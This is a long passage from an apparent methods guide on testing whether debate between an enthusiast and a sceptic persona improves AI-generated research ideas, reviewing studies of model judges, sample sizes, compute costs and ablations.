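Repetition scores rose as the debates went on. Some of this rise is automatic, because later claims have more earlier ones to resemble. But a model judge also tended to rate debates with higher repetition scores as worse. An increase of 0.01 in the score was associated with a drop of 0.16 points in the rating for the argument's development and 0.10 points in the rating for its final quality. Debates in Chinese were more repetitive than those in English, scoring about 0.05 higher.

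The score does not distinguish pointless restatements from rebuttals, because a rebuttal has to mention the claim it answers. On 200 pairs of claims, its correlation with human judgements of repetition was only about 0.2, so it is more useful for comparing many debates than for deciding when to stop one. The debates also involved four different models, and two personas of a single model might repeat themselves more.

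The sceptic has to name an observation that would settle each objection. Someone reading a transcript can use these observations to spot repetition, because two objections that call for the same observation are probably the same objection in different words. If every objection in a round repeats an earlier one, another round is unlikely to help.

Asking for new material helps a little. Lai told debaters to add at least one new argument, example, mechanism, affected group or trade-off in each turn, which lowered the scores in all six languages tested. It improved judged engagement and final quality significantly only in English. For a sceptic, such a demand could also encourage invented objections. A safer addition to its prompt is:

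> Raise a new objection only if a different observation would settle it. When you return to an earlier objection, keep its number and say what is still missing.

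## Judging whether the ideas are better

A debate can avoid all of these faults and still not improve the idea. Readers can use the log of objections to judge whether the two sides argued properly, but to judge whether the final idea is better than the one it replaced, someone has to compare the two. In that comparison, the debated idea has some advantages unrelated to its quality.

### Why a debated idea can look better than it is

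One advantage of debated ideas is their length. Most objections add something to the text, such as a control, a caveat or an extra measurement, and judges may take the added detail as a sign of care. *DesignTaste* (2026), a test of visual designs made by AI, cites a study by Zheng and colleagues of length bias in model judges.

A debated idea also comes with answers to likely objections. A reviewer who thinks of a problem and finds it already mentioned will probably feel reassured, whether or not the answer is good. In the invented example, the final plan includes a comparison between rewording a question and repeating it. That makes the plan better, but it doesn't make rewording more likely to work better than repeating. The first draft had the same weakness but didn't mention it. Admitting limitations will probably reassure the reviewer too, because it sounds balanced.

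Reviewers may also credit a proposal for work that is later dropped. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out ideas that reviewers had already rated. One AI-generated idea included having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's output, which was a major reason reviewers found it exciting. The researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead, and a later reviewer listed the missing human evaluation as a weakness. A researcher carrying out the enthusiast's idea could likewise drop the promised human check of 200 cases.

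A proposal's presentation is a poor guide to its other qualities. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI proposals with papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the papers least in presentation and most in expected success.

### A fair test

The following procedure removes most of these advantages:

1. Choose the problems in advance. Have each method produce one idea per problem, using the same model and the same papers, and keep every idea, including the bad ones.
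2. Put all the ideas into one template with a word limit, and delete any trace of the debate.
3. Show the judges each pair in random order, without saying which method produced which idea.
4. Ask for separate verdicts on novelty, feasibility, likely truth and importance, as well as an overall preference.
5. Before anyone sees a verdict, write down the main criterion, the number of comparisons, how to treat ties and which statistical test to use.

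Step 2 is harder than it looks. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* describes the most careful early attempt, which compared ideas from language-processing researchers with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both sets of ideas followed a template with fields such as motivation, proposed method and fallback plan. A model then rewrote every idea in the same style, and one of the researchers checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI and human ideas apart were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The AI ideas were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones.

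A word limit deals with that, but it may cut details that made the debated idea better, so it should leave room for the claim, the reason to believe it and the main experiment. It also helps to ask a few judges to guess which idea came from a debate. If they are right much more than half the time, the judging isn't really blind.

Step 4 is needed because an overall score can miss most of what a debate changes. In the same study, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match) and novelty (0.73), but almost not at all with feasibility (0.10), so a debate that made ideas much more feasible would hardly have affected the overall score.

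A newer test shows that models can do much better on one part of a research idea than on another. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. According to Yang Liang's report for DoNews (2026), OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of the comparisons on design, while no OpenAI model won more than half on the choice of question.

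Step 5 matters because the same data can support different conclusions. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* collected 181 reviews of 43 ideas that researchers had carried out. When Si and colleagues treated each review as a separate data point, human ideas scored significantly higher than AI ideas on four of the five main measures. When they averaged the reviews of each idea and treated each idea as one data point, no difference was significant. The second analysis is safer because several reviews of one idea are not independent evidence about a method. A test of debate should likewise treat each problem as one data point.

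### How well researchers and models judge proposals

Even a fair procedure needs judges who can tell good ideas from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models do this for proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. The work came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic, which makes Claude, in August 2026.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. The study recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored the three proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

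The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals between which a researcher had a clear preference. The researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and score them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. For each of the 92 remaining pairs, a model has to predict which proposal the researcher preferred.

To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared each preference with scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. The preferences and scores matched 77% of the time. This estimate is probably a little low because it combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they matched 83% of the time.

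The models did much worse. Claude Fable 5 got 60% right, Kimi K3 59% and Grok 4.5 58%, while Claude Opus 5 got 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so every model except Fable 5 was within the range of guessing, and Fable 5 was only just outside it. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. A better reason to think that Fable 5 has some skill is that it improved with more reasoning, from 48% to 60% when comparing proposals and from 46% to 58% when scoring them one at a time.

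Many of the models were also sensitive to the order of the two proposals. Swapping them changed the probability that a model gave to its preference, and the largest average change was 25 percentage points, for Qwen3.7-Max. However, that model's answers also moved by 16 points when it judged the proposals again in the same order. Fable 5's answers moved by about 4 points in both cases. Anyone using a model judge should therefore run each pair in both orders, more than once, and average the results.

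Models also did especially badly when both proposals answered the same question. This weakness matters more for testing debate, because a debated idea and its rival always answer the same question. On such pairs, Fable 5 was right only 31% of the time, compared with 69% on pairs from different questions. The models' explanations suggest that they were judging how well each proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average. There were only 18 same-question pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it would be easy to hide the question in a test of debate too. The judge would still need the constraints to assess feasibility.

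Asking models about one quality at a time may help too. When the models judged only which proposal was more novel, their answers correlated moderately with the researchers' overall preferences (0.36 to 0.51 for five leading models). But the models' own overall preferences mostly followed their judgments of importance, and novelty had almost no effect.

The researchers needed help to agree as well. The table shows how often their preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of colleagues outside their discussion:

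| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues correctly report that discussion and confidence filtering together raised agreement from 53% to 68%, but discussion did not raise agreement when all preferences were counted. Among confident researchers, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after, but this could be due to chance, because the figures come from only 70 and 58 comparisons. The results more clearly support asking judges how confident they are and deciding in advance whether to count uncertain verdicts.

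Some of the disagreements were avoidable. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how a technique or a future model would behave, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as novelty and tractability. Scoring each quality separately would at least show the last kind of disagreement.

These results do not show that a model is a worse judge than a researcher working alone, because the researchers had been able to talk to one another and the models had not. A reader pointed this out in a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, and one of the paper's authors replied that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The same reader wondered whether a debate among models would close the gap, which nobody seems to have tested on these proposals.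 Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

The newest model with published scores is Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Newer models have done well on a different test of research judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them plan a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts and was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. But a model in that test sees each experiment's result before planning the next, whereas a judge of proposals has to assess them without any results.

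### Model judges that rarely say no

The largest comparison of scientists' ratings with model judges' ratings is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which covers biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. The team took the research problem from each of 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) and had 26 models propose hypotheses about it. They then asked the preprints' authors to rate five of the hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. After removing careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of the 6,749 scientists who took part.

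Three models received the same rating instructions as the scientists. Their ratings correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35 on any of the qualities, mainly because the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores hardly changed this.

A judge like this will tend to give the original idea and the debated idea nearly the same score. Asking it to choose between two ideas works a little better. Model judges asked to choose matched the scientists' preferences 53–61% of the time, but their choices changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning. For comparison, independent reviewers of papers submitted to 46 conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

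The judges also favoured machine-written ideas. DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The authors did not rate their own hypotheses in the same way, so the AI ones may really have been more novel, but the scientists' ratings don't support that. In a test of debate, a model usually writes both ideas, so this bias may partly cancel out, unless the debate makes one idea sound more like a model's writing than the other. The choice of judge can also decide the result. In one comparison of debate with simpler methods, a model judge reversed the authors' ranking.

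A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, did better after Bao and colleagues trained it on the scientists' preferences. Its biology version picked the hypothesis the scientists considered more novel 69% of the time. Someone without such training data can at least check a judge before relying on it, by including some ideas that specialists agree are bad among those it rates. In *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, Wiggers (2026) announces public data and code for checking judgements of novelty.

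The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended mainly on how likely they thought it was to be true, and much less on its novelty or feasibility, whereas the language-processing reviewers gave high overall scores to novel ideas. A debate that makes ideas more plausible but less novel might therefore score better with biologists than with computer scientists, which is another reason to report the qualities separately.

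The models also seldom proposed that an expected effect does not exist. The authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed such a hypothesis, no model did. A sceptic might help, since it would naturally argue that there is no effect. The study didn't test this, because the models generated their hypotheses in a single round without a critic.

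The scientists also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their ratings. The three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research) are older than most of the models tested on TASTE, but the newer models' results there give little reason to expect that the problem has gone away.

### How many comparisons a test needs

An unreliable judge makes a real improvement harder to see. Suppose that debate produces the better idea for 60% of problems, and call this true win rate w. If the judge is right with probability a, the debated idea will win a share q of the comparisons:

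q = a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w)

Suppose the debated idea is better in 60% of comparisons and the judge is right 77% of the time. The share of comparisons the debated idea wins is then q = 0.77 × 0.6 + 0.23 × 0.4 = 0.554. The first term covers debated ideas that are better and correctly judged so, and the second covers those that are worse but win by mistake. A real improvement of ten points over an even split is therefore measured as about five.

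The number of comparisons needed to tell q from 50% is approximately

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (q − 0.5)²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two methods were equally good, the test would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| How often the judge is right | Expected share of wins for debate | Comparisons needed |
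|---|---|---|
| Always | 60.0% | About 190 |
| 77% of the time | 55.4% | About 670 |
| 60% of the time | 52.0% | About 4,900 |

The second and third rows use the scores of the researchers and Fable 5 on TASTE. Both scores are probably higher than they would be here, because TASTE kept only pairs with a clear winner, while two versions of the same idea may be very similar. At ten minutes per proposal, 670 comparisons would take experts about 220 hours.

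Having more judges assess each pair would reduce the number of pairs needed, but not the total number of judgements. If three judges who are each right 77% of the time made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 87% of the time. About 365 pairs would then be enough, but they would require nearly 1,100 judgements. Since ideas are easy to generate and experts' time is limited, it is usually better to give each judge new pairs.

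The calculation assumes that every pair comes from a different problem and that the judge's mistakes do not favour either method. The second assumption is more likely to fail. If the two methods are equally good but the judge favours long, careful-sounding proposals, it might be right 87% of the time when the debated idea is better and 67% of the time when the other one is. Its average accuracy would still be 77%, but debate would win 0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 60% of the comparisons. Adding more comparisons would only make this false result look more certain, so matching the proposals' length and format matters more than a large sample.

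A win rate near 50% can also mean either that the proposals are equally good or that the judges can't tell which are better. In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues compared human proposals with those from their AI system, and each side won about half the time. But the researchers judging them agreed with one another only about half the time, so the even split doesn't establish that the proposals were equally good.

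Most people who use the technique will never run hundreds of comparisons. They could run ten, but the debated idea would have to win at least nine for the result to be significant at the 5% level. A test that small can detect a very large improvement or decline, but will usually miss smaller ones.

### Ratings and outcomes

Even a large and fair test measures what judges think of an idea, which may differ from how the idea turns out. Two studies by Si and colleagues show how wide that gap can be. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 researchers reviewed ideas on seven topics in language processing. On average, they rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a significant difference. When one half of an idea's reviewers placed it in the top or bottom quarter, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time. The best model judge agreed with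 the reviewers 53.3% of the time.

For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Si and colleagues had registered the design and hypotheses in advance.

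| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |

After the ideas were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas had scored higher at first but ended up lower, although the final differences were not significant when each idea was treated as one data point. Scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, so a high rating on paper was a poor predictor of how well a project would do.

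Unrealistic promises explain only a small part of the fall. Researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six of the AI projects, but leaving those out did not change the conclusions. The bigger factor was that, before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs.

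The ideas came from a 2024 model and were all about prompting language models, so the gap may differ in size today or in other fields. How hard it is to predict results from a proposal is less likely to have changed, since the reviewers were human experts. A good sceptic could raise many of the points the reviewers missed, such as a missing baseline, which would be a real benefit of debate, although it can't supply the results.

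Nobody appears to have carried out debated and undebated ideas side by side. Many users could do a small version of this, because the sceptic has to name an observation that would settle each objection. The user can make the easiest observation that could rule out the idea before spending more time on either version. In the invented example, the user would take 100 of the questions with known answers and check whether rewording them catches more errors than repeating them.

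## Comparing debate with simpler uses of the same model

A debate can improve its first idea and still be a poor use of the model, because the same computing could have gone into something simpler. It has four main rivals, and each comparison tests a different part of the technique:

- Beating a single pass shows only that the extra work achieved something.
- Beating self-critique shows that the opposed personas matter, and not just the revising.
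- In best-of-N, the model writes N independent ideas and a judge keeps the one it rates highest. This comparison tests whether it is better to revise one idea or to look for another.
- With longer reasoning, the model thinks for longer before it answers, all in one call. This comparison tests whether the argument needs separate turns.

### What a debate costs

Suppose that the prompt, including the problem statement and one role's instructions, takes up 1,000 tokens and that each call writes 600. Three rounds need six calls, and the moderator makes a seventh. If they share a transcript, the first call reads 1,000 tokens, the second reads 1,600 and the seventh reads 4,600. In general, n calls with a prompt of P tokens and W tokens written per call read a total of

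nP + W × n(n − 1)/2

The debate here takes 7,000 + 600 × 21 = 19,600 input tokens and 4,200 output tokens. Generating seven ideas independently also takes 4,200 output tokens but only 7,000 input tokens, because no call's input includes another call's output.

The last column of this table shows cost relative to a single pass, which is set to 1, assuming that a token written costs five times as much as a token read.

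| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 1.0 |
| Seven independent ideas | 7 | 7,000 | 4,200 | 7.0 |
| Seven ideas and a judge that reads them all | 8 | 12,200 | 4,300 | 8.4 |
| Debate in separate contexts | 7 | 14,800 | 4,200 | 9.0 |
| Debate with a shared transcript | 7 | 19,600 | 4,200 | 10.2 |
| Self-critique with three revisions | 7 | 19,600 | 4,200 | 10.2 |
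| One call with 7,320 tokens of reasoning | 1 | 1,000 | 7,920 | 10.2 |

With separate contexts, the sceptic reads the prompt and the current idea, the enthusiast also reads the latest objections, and the moderator reads everything.

Self-critique uses seven calls (a draft, three reviews and three revisions), the same number as the shared debate. The user can therefore easily test whether the personas help by running the same seven calls again with neutral instructions.

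The relative gap between debating and sampling shrinks as the prompt gets longer. If the user adds 50,000 tokens of papers to the prompt, every call has to read them, and debating uses only about 3.5% more input tokens than generating seven independent ideas. Models that reason before they answer also write text that the user may never see but usually pays for, so a fair comparison should count those tokens too.

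Best-of-N is limited by how well the judge can pick the best idea. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of seven is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, but a judge whose ratings have a correlation of r with true quality gains only 1.35r on average. The model judges in Bao and colleagues' study had correlations with scientists' ratings of at most 0.35, which would make the gain at most about 0.47 standard deviations. For a judge no better than guessing, like most of the models on TASTE, best-of-N gains nothing over a single pass and uses more compute. A debate could therefore beat best-of-N when a model is the judge, but lose to it when a specialist reads the seven short ideas and chooses.

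### A favourable result from battery research

Oh and colleagues built their Multi-Persona Debate System on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each problem, it collects the abstracts of up to 500 papers per topic and derives two personas from them, one concerned with materials and the other with manufacturing. In each of three rounds, each persona looks for hidden failures and practical gaps in the other's latest proposal, then revises its own. A moderator combines the compatible parts into a compromise.

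To test the system, the researchers turned 30 published battery papers into design problems and supplied only literature from before each paper's year of publication. They compared five versions:

| Version | Literature | Personas | Debate | Mean score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | No | No | No | 8.93 |
| Literature alone | Yes | No | No | 6.90 |
| Personas alone | Yes | Yes | No | 9.00 |
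| Debate alone | Yes | No | Yes | 12.67 |
| Personas with debate | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13.27 |

The last four rows show that debate had a much larger effect than personas. Adding debate raised the score by 5.77 points without personas and by 4.27 with them. Adding personas raised it by 2.10 points without debate but only 0.60 with it, a difference that may be too small to distinguish from chance with 30 cases.

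But the experiment changed several things at once when it added debate. The versions without debate answered in a single call, while two debaters taking three turns each need at least six calls. The debaters also worked from separate pools of literature, and the other versions received one merged pool. No version revised its proposal without an opponent, so self-critique alone might have produced much of the same gain.

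The scoring is a bigger problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the proposals and judged them, without being told which version had produced each one. It gave up to five points each for novelty, originality of mechanism, reframing of trade-offs and integration of perspectives. The full system had its largest advantage on integration of perspectives, but a compromise between a materials specialist and a manufacturing specialist is almost certain to integrate perspectives, whether or not the battery would work. The rubric has no score for feasibility or likely truth.

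Literature alone, which gave the model hundreds of relevant abstracts, lowered the score by about two points, which also suggests that the judge was rewarding a style of answer. Oh and colleagues suggest that without a persona the model tended to summarise the evidence. If so, part of debate's 5.77-point lead over literature alone came from getting the model to make a proposal at all. Debate alone scored 3.74 points higher than the bare model.

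Two of the problems were examined more closely. For a sodium-ion battery, the bare model suggested hollow "yolk-shell" particles, while the debate arrived at porous spray-dried spheres, which are closer to what the original researchers had made. This favours the debate system, although the bare model was given no literature and Gemini's training data may have included the original 2017 paper. For a solid-state battery, the debate kept the bare model's basic concept but added a specific rule for how much electrolyte should coat the particles and how much should fill the gaps between them.

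The system also identified washing as the likely cause of failures when researchers made a battery material in the laboratory. The particles looked more uniform after gentler washing, but the researchers did not check whether a single pass by the same model would have identified the same step.

### An unfavourable result from economics

*Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against debate. Havranek and Irsova tested two debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, which they had built themselves and expected to win. For each of 44 meta-analyses in economics (papers that combine the results of many earlier studies), its authors ranked three AI reports by how useful they were for improving the paper. One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and each tool wrote one of the other two. All three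 had the same length and template, and the authors did not know which was which. Havranek and Irsova had registered their plan in advance.

The authors preferred the single pass. Its average rank was better than mad-research's by 0.66 (95% interval 0.32 to 1.00) and better than paper-workshop's by 0.57 (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked just these three reports, the average ranks were about 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research; random ranking would give each an average of 2. Paper-workshop used about thirty times as many tokens as the single pass, so matching the compute could hardly have helped debate.

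The result also depended on who was judging. Havranek and Irsova asked Gemini which report it would have chosen in the authors' place, because no Gemini model had written any of them. It would have put paper-workshop first. Three AI judges compared the AI reports with the journal referee's real report and almost always ranked the referee's report last. Authors who remembered that report usually ranked it first, and never last.

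This makes Oh and colleagues' scores harder to trust, since a Gemini model was the only judge there too. The same applies to *Discuss More, Comment Less*, in which AI judges gave discussions among several reviewing roles win rates of 75.0–92.5% for the overall quality of revised papers. One of the two studies measured whether a report was useful, and the other whether the revised paper was better. Still, the favourable results for debate have come mostly from model judges.

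Havranek and Irsova's experiment used papers that their authors had already finished, so a report could only point out problems. Debate might help more with a new idea, when the proposer can still change direction. The length limit on all the reports may also have removed detail that the debates had added, although without it the longer reports would have had an unfair advantage. The authors also judged usefulness themselves, and an author may find an objection unhelpful because it is wrong or because acting on it would mean redoing the study.

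For users of the technique, the result mainly concerns the sceptic. It suggests that a strong model asked once for its criticisms may already give the most useful ones, and that arguing over them can make the list worse. Similarly, *Tree-of-Concerns* found that a debate between one sceptic and an advocate barely improved the share of valid objections.

### Removing the debate from a larger system

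Another way to measure what debate contributes is to remove it from a system that uses it. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AutoResearchClaw* with a program that carries out machine-learning research from the initial question to the finished paper. Its debates have roles much like the enthusiast and the sceptic. Before the experiments, an Innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a Contrarian looks for weaknesses and a Pragmatist considers the time and equipment available. After the experiments, an Optimist, a Skeptic and a Methodologist argue about the results. Another agent combines each group's views.

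On ten topics, papers from the full system averaged 5.62 out of 10, and papers from the system without debate averaged 4.25. Liu and colleagues report p = 0.003 for the difference, and no other single component affected quality as much. This comparison is better evidence than one between two unrelated systems, because the rest of the program stayed the same.

It still doesn't show that debate improved the ideas. Liu and colleagues removed both debates together and scored whole papers, so the gain could have come from the second debate, in which a sceptic questions weak results before anyone writes them up. Another of their tests supports this possibility. When a person guided only the literature screening, hypotheses and experimental design, papers averaged 4.28, compared with 4.03 for the fully automatic system. Guidance at six points across the whole process raised the average to 7.27.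 If human help with the hypotheses made so little difference to the paper, the first debate may not have made much either.

The same figures allow a rough comparison with best-of-N. In the test without debate, the researchers ran each version three times per topic and kept the highest score. In the test of human guidance, they ran the fully automatic system once, and it averaged 4.03. Keeping the best of three runs seems to have added about 1.6 points, slightly more than debate's 1.37. Liu and colleagues warn against comparing the two tests directly, and the 4.03 covers only the eight topics on which the system produced a valid paper. Selecting by the final score also inflates the result, because it picks out lucky scores as well as good papers. Even so, the comparison is a reason to measure the gain from simply running the model again before trying debate.

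The judge also missed errors. When Liu and colleagues switched off the component that checks every number against the experiments, the number of papers judged acceptable rose from three to five, but three of those five contained numbers that nobody had measured. The debates didn't catch everything either. In one fully automatic run, eight methods for evaluating models gave identical results because the experiment had gone wrong, and the system still wrote a complete paper about them.

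### Debate against self-critique

In *InfAL*, Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues (2025) come closest to the comparison that matters most for the personas. The task was to generate research ideas, and one of the methods they compared was self-critique, in which one model plays three roles. A generator writes an idea, a critic gives constructive feedback and the generator revises. After each revision, a stopping judge decides whether the idea has improved, and the process ends when it hasn't. The critic isn't a committed sceptic, and the generator never has to defend its idea.

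The researchers took the reference lists of 500 papers from 2024 and had each method propose three ideas from the abstracts of the cited works. GPT-4o then ranked these together with the idea from the actual paper. If the actual idea came in position k out of the four, the method's score was

Q = (k − 1)/3

so Q is 1 when all three generated ideas beat the published one and 0 when none does. The averages with GPT-4o as the writer were:

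| Method | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | 0.808 | 0.171 |
| Self-critique | 0.952 | 0.342 |
| InfAL | 0.981 | 0.550 |

Guo and colleagues report that InfAL increased novelty by 21% and feasibility by 322% over the first idea. The feasibility increase should be 222%, because the score rose from 0.171 to 0.550. Compared with self-critique, InfAL increased novelty by 3% and feasibility by 61%. Most of the improvement in novelty therefore came from revising the idea, which doesn't require a separate critic. The larger gain in feasibility fits the general picture that critics are better at making an idea workable than at making it original.

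But the novelty and feasibility scores come from separate runs, with the agents told to improve one quality in each, so the table doesn't show that any single idea became both more novel and more feasible. Smaller models also did surprisingly well. GPT-4o mini scored 0.762 for feasibility, well above GPT-4o, perhaps because simpler ideas are easier to carry out.

Removing one role at a time, on 100 of the papers, gave an unexpected result:

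| Version | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| All three roles | 0.983 | 0.521 |
| No critic | 0.967 | 0.505 |
| No stopping judge, always seven revisions | 0.974 | 0.220 |

Removing the critic made almost no difference, while removing the stopping judge cut feasibility by more than half. That drop is hard to explain by too many revisions. The full system usually stopped after five or six, but Guo and colleagues also found that scores level off as revisions continue, which doesn't fit a collapse by the seventh. The test gives little support to the belief that criticism from a separate role is what improves the ideas. Ueda and colleagues' comparisons with self-critique, in which quality barely changed, also give it little support.

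GPT-4o did all this judging, and the check against people was weak. For that check, ten PhD students ranked 20 sets of ideas. Guo and colleagues defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between the students' Q and GPT-4o's, and reported 90% for novelty and 70% for feasibility. Two judges who both ranked at random would average 58% agreement on this measure, so the agreement on feasibility, where InfAL had its clearest advantage over self-critique, is not far above chance.

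### Debate on questions with known answers

Scoring against an answer key avoids the doubts about judges. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine sets of questions, giving 36 combinations of model and question set for each method. They set each debate to use about six model calls. One of the methods was Liang and colleagues' debate between an affirmative and a negative debater, from which the enthusiast and the sceptic derive directly.

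That method never did significantly better than a single call with the instruction "Let's think step by step". It tied in 8 of the 36 pairings and lost in 28. The other four methods each won two to five pairings. With GPT-4o-mini on competition mathematics, the affirmative and negative debaters solved 51.9% of the problems, compared with 72.9% for one step-by-step answer and 74.0% for a majority vote among several.

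A count of the changed answers shows that the opposed debaters corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones, much as Smit and colleagues had found. More cautious methods overturned fewer right answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones. Extra rounds and extra debaters seldom helped, and using the additional tokens for voting worked better.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why earlier papers were more positive. Most debate methods did better than simply asking the model for the answer, which several papers had used as their main comparison. Asking the model to reason step by step, which takes little extra computation, removed that advantage. For research ideas, the equivalent precaution is to give the single pass the same detailed instructions as the enthusiast. Otherwise the debate may produce better results because of its better prompt.

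The paper's most hopeful finding came from mixing models. In a simple debate where each turn came at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy averaged 76.7% across nine tests. The two models reasoning alone averaged 72.5%, but GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 77.0%, based on the scores in the paper. The mixed debate therefore did better than picking one of the two models at random, but no better than using GPT-4o-mini once.

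These results apply only partly to research ideas. The questions mostly require one piece of knowledge, as Zhang and colleagues point out, while a research idea usually requires several. The models also date from 2024, when most leading models did not yet reason at length before answering.

### Models that already argue with themselves

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, often including objections. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that these models do well partly because they simulate a conversation between different points of view. On 8,262 problems, they compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with that of similar models without reasoning training. They used another model to mark question-and-answer exchanges, changes of perspective, conflicts between views and reconciliations in the text.

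After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to include questions and answers, 21.3 points more likely to include a change of perspective and 19.1 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. The differences for QwQ-32B were larger. These features were more common on hard problems. On one chemistry problem, the model doing the marking identified five points of view in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a critical checker that doubted earlier assumptions. DeepSeek-V3 worked straight through the same problem with no internal disagreement and got it wrong.

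To test whether such habits cause better answers, Kim and colleagues altered a feature, or pattern of internal activity, in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. The feature is active on words like "Oh!" in conversation. The model played Countdown, where the task is to reach a target such as 32 by combining the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made the model change perspective more often and produced more conflict between perspectives.

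Strengthening the feature for words that express surprise also made the model check its work far more often, so checking may explain as much of the benefit as conversation does. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, checking and similar strategies account for only part of the gain. But strengthening other conversational features, chosen at random, raised accuracy by just 4.2 points more than strengthening features unrelated to conversation. A word that expresses surprise may help more than other conversational features because it makes the model stop and reconsider.

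The training experiments are harder to dismiss. When small models were rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers, their outputs began to include self-questioning and changes of perspective without any instruction. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early on.

This supports the idea that a model reasons better when it raises objections to its own work. It also suggests that a reasoning model asked for one idea may already have put that idea through something like a debate, so prompting it to play two scientists would repeat that work. That would help explain why a single pass by a leading model did so well in Havranek and Irsova's experiment. But Kim and colleagues didn't compare internal arguments with prompted ones, and their main tests have checkable answers. A prompted debate also has the practical advantage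 of leaving a numbered list of objections that a person can read and answer.

None of these studies compared a debate about research ideas with best-of-N or with longer reasoning at matched compute. The table compares the studies on the five features introduced at the start.

| Study | Models | Opposed attitudes | Task | Judged by | Matched compute | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
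| Oh and colleagues | One | Partly: two specialists criticise each other | Battery designs | The same model | No | Better by 5.77 points out of 20 without personas, 4.27 with them |
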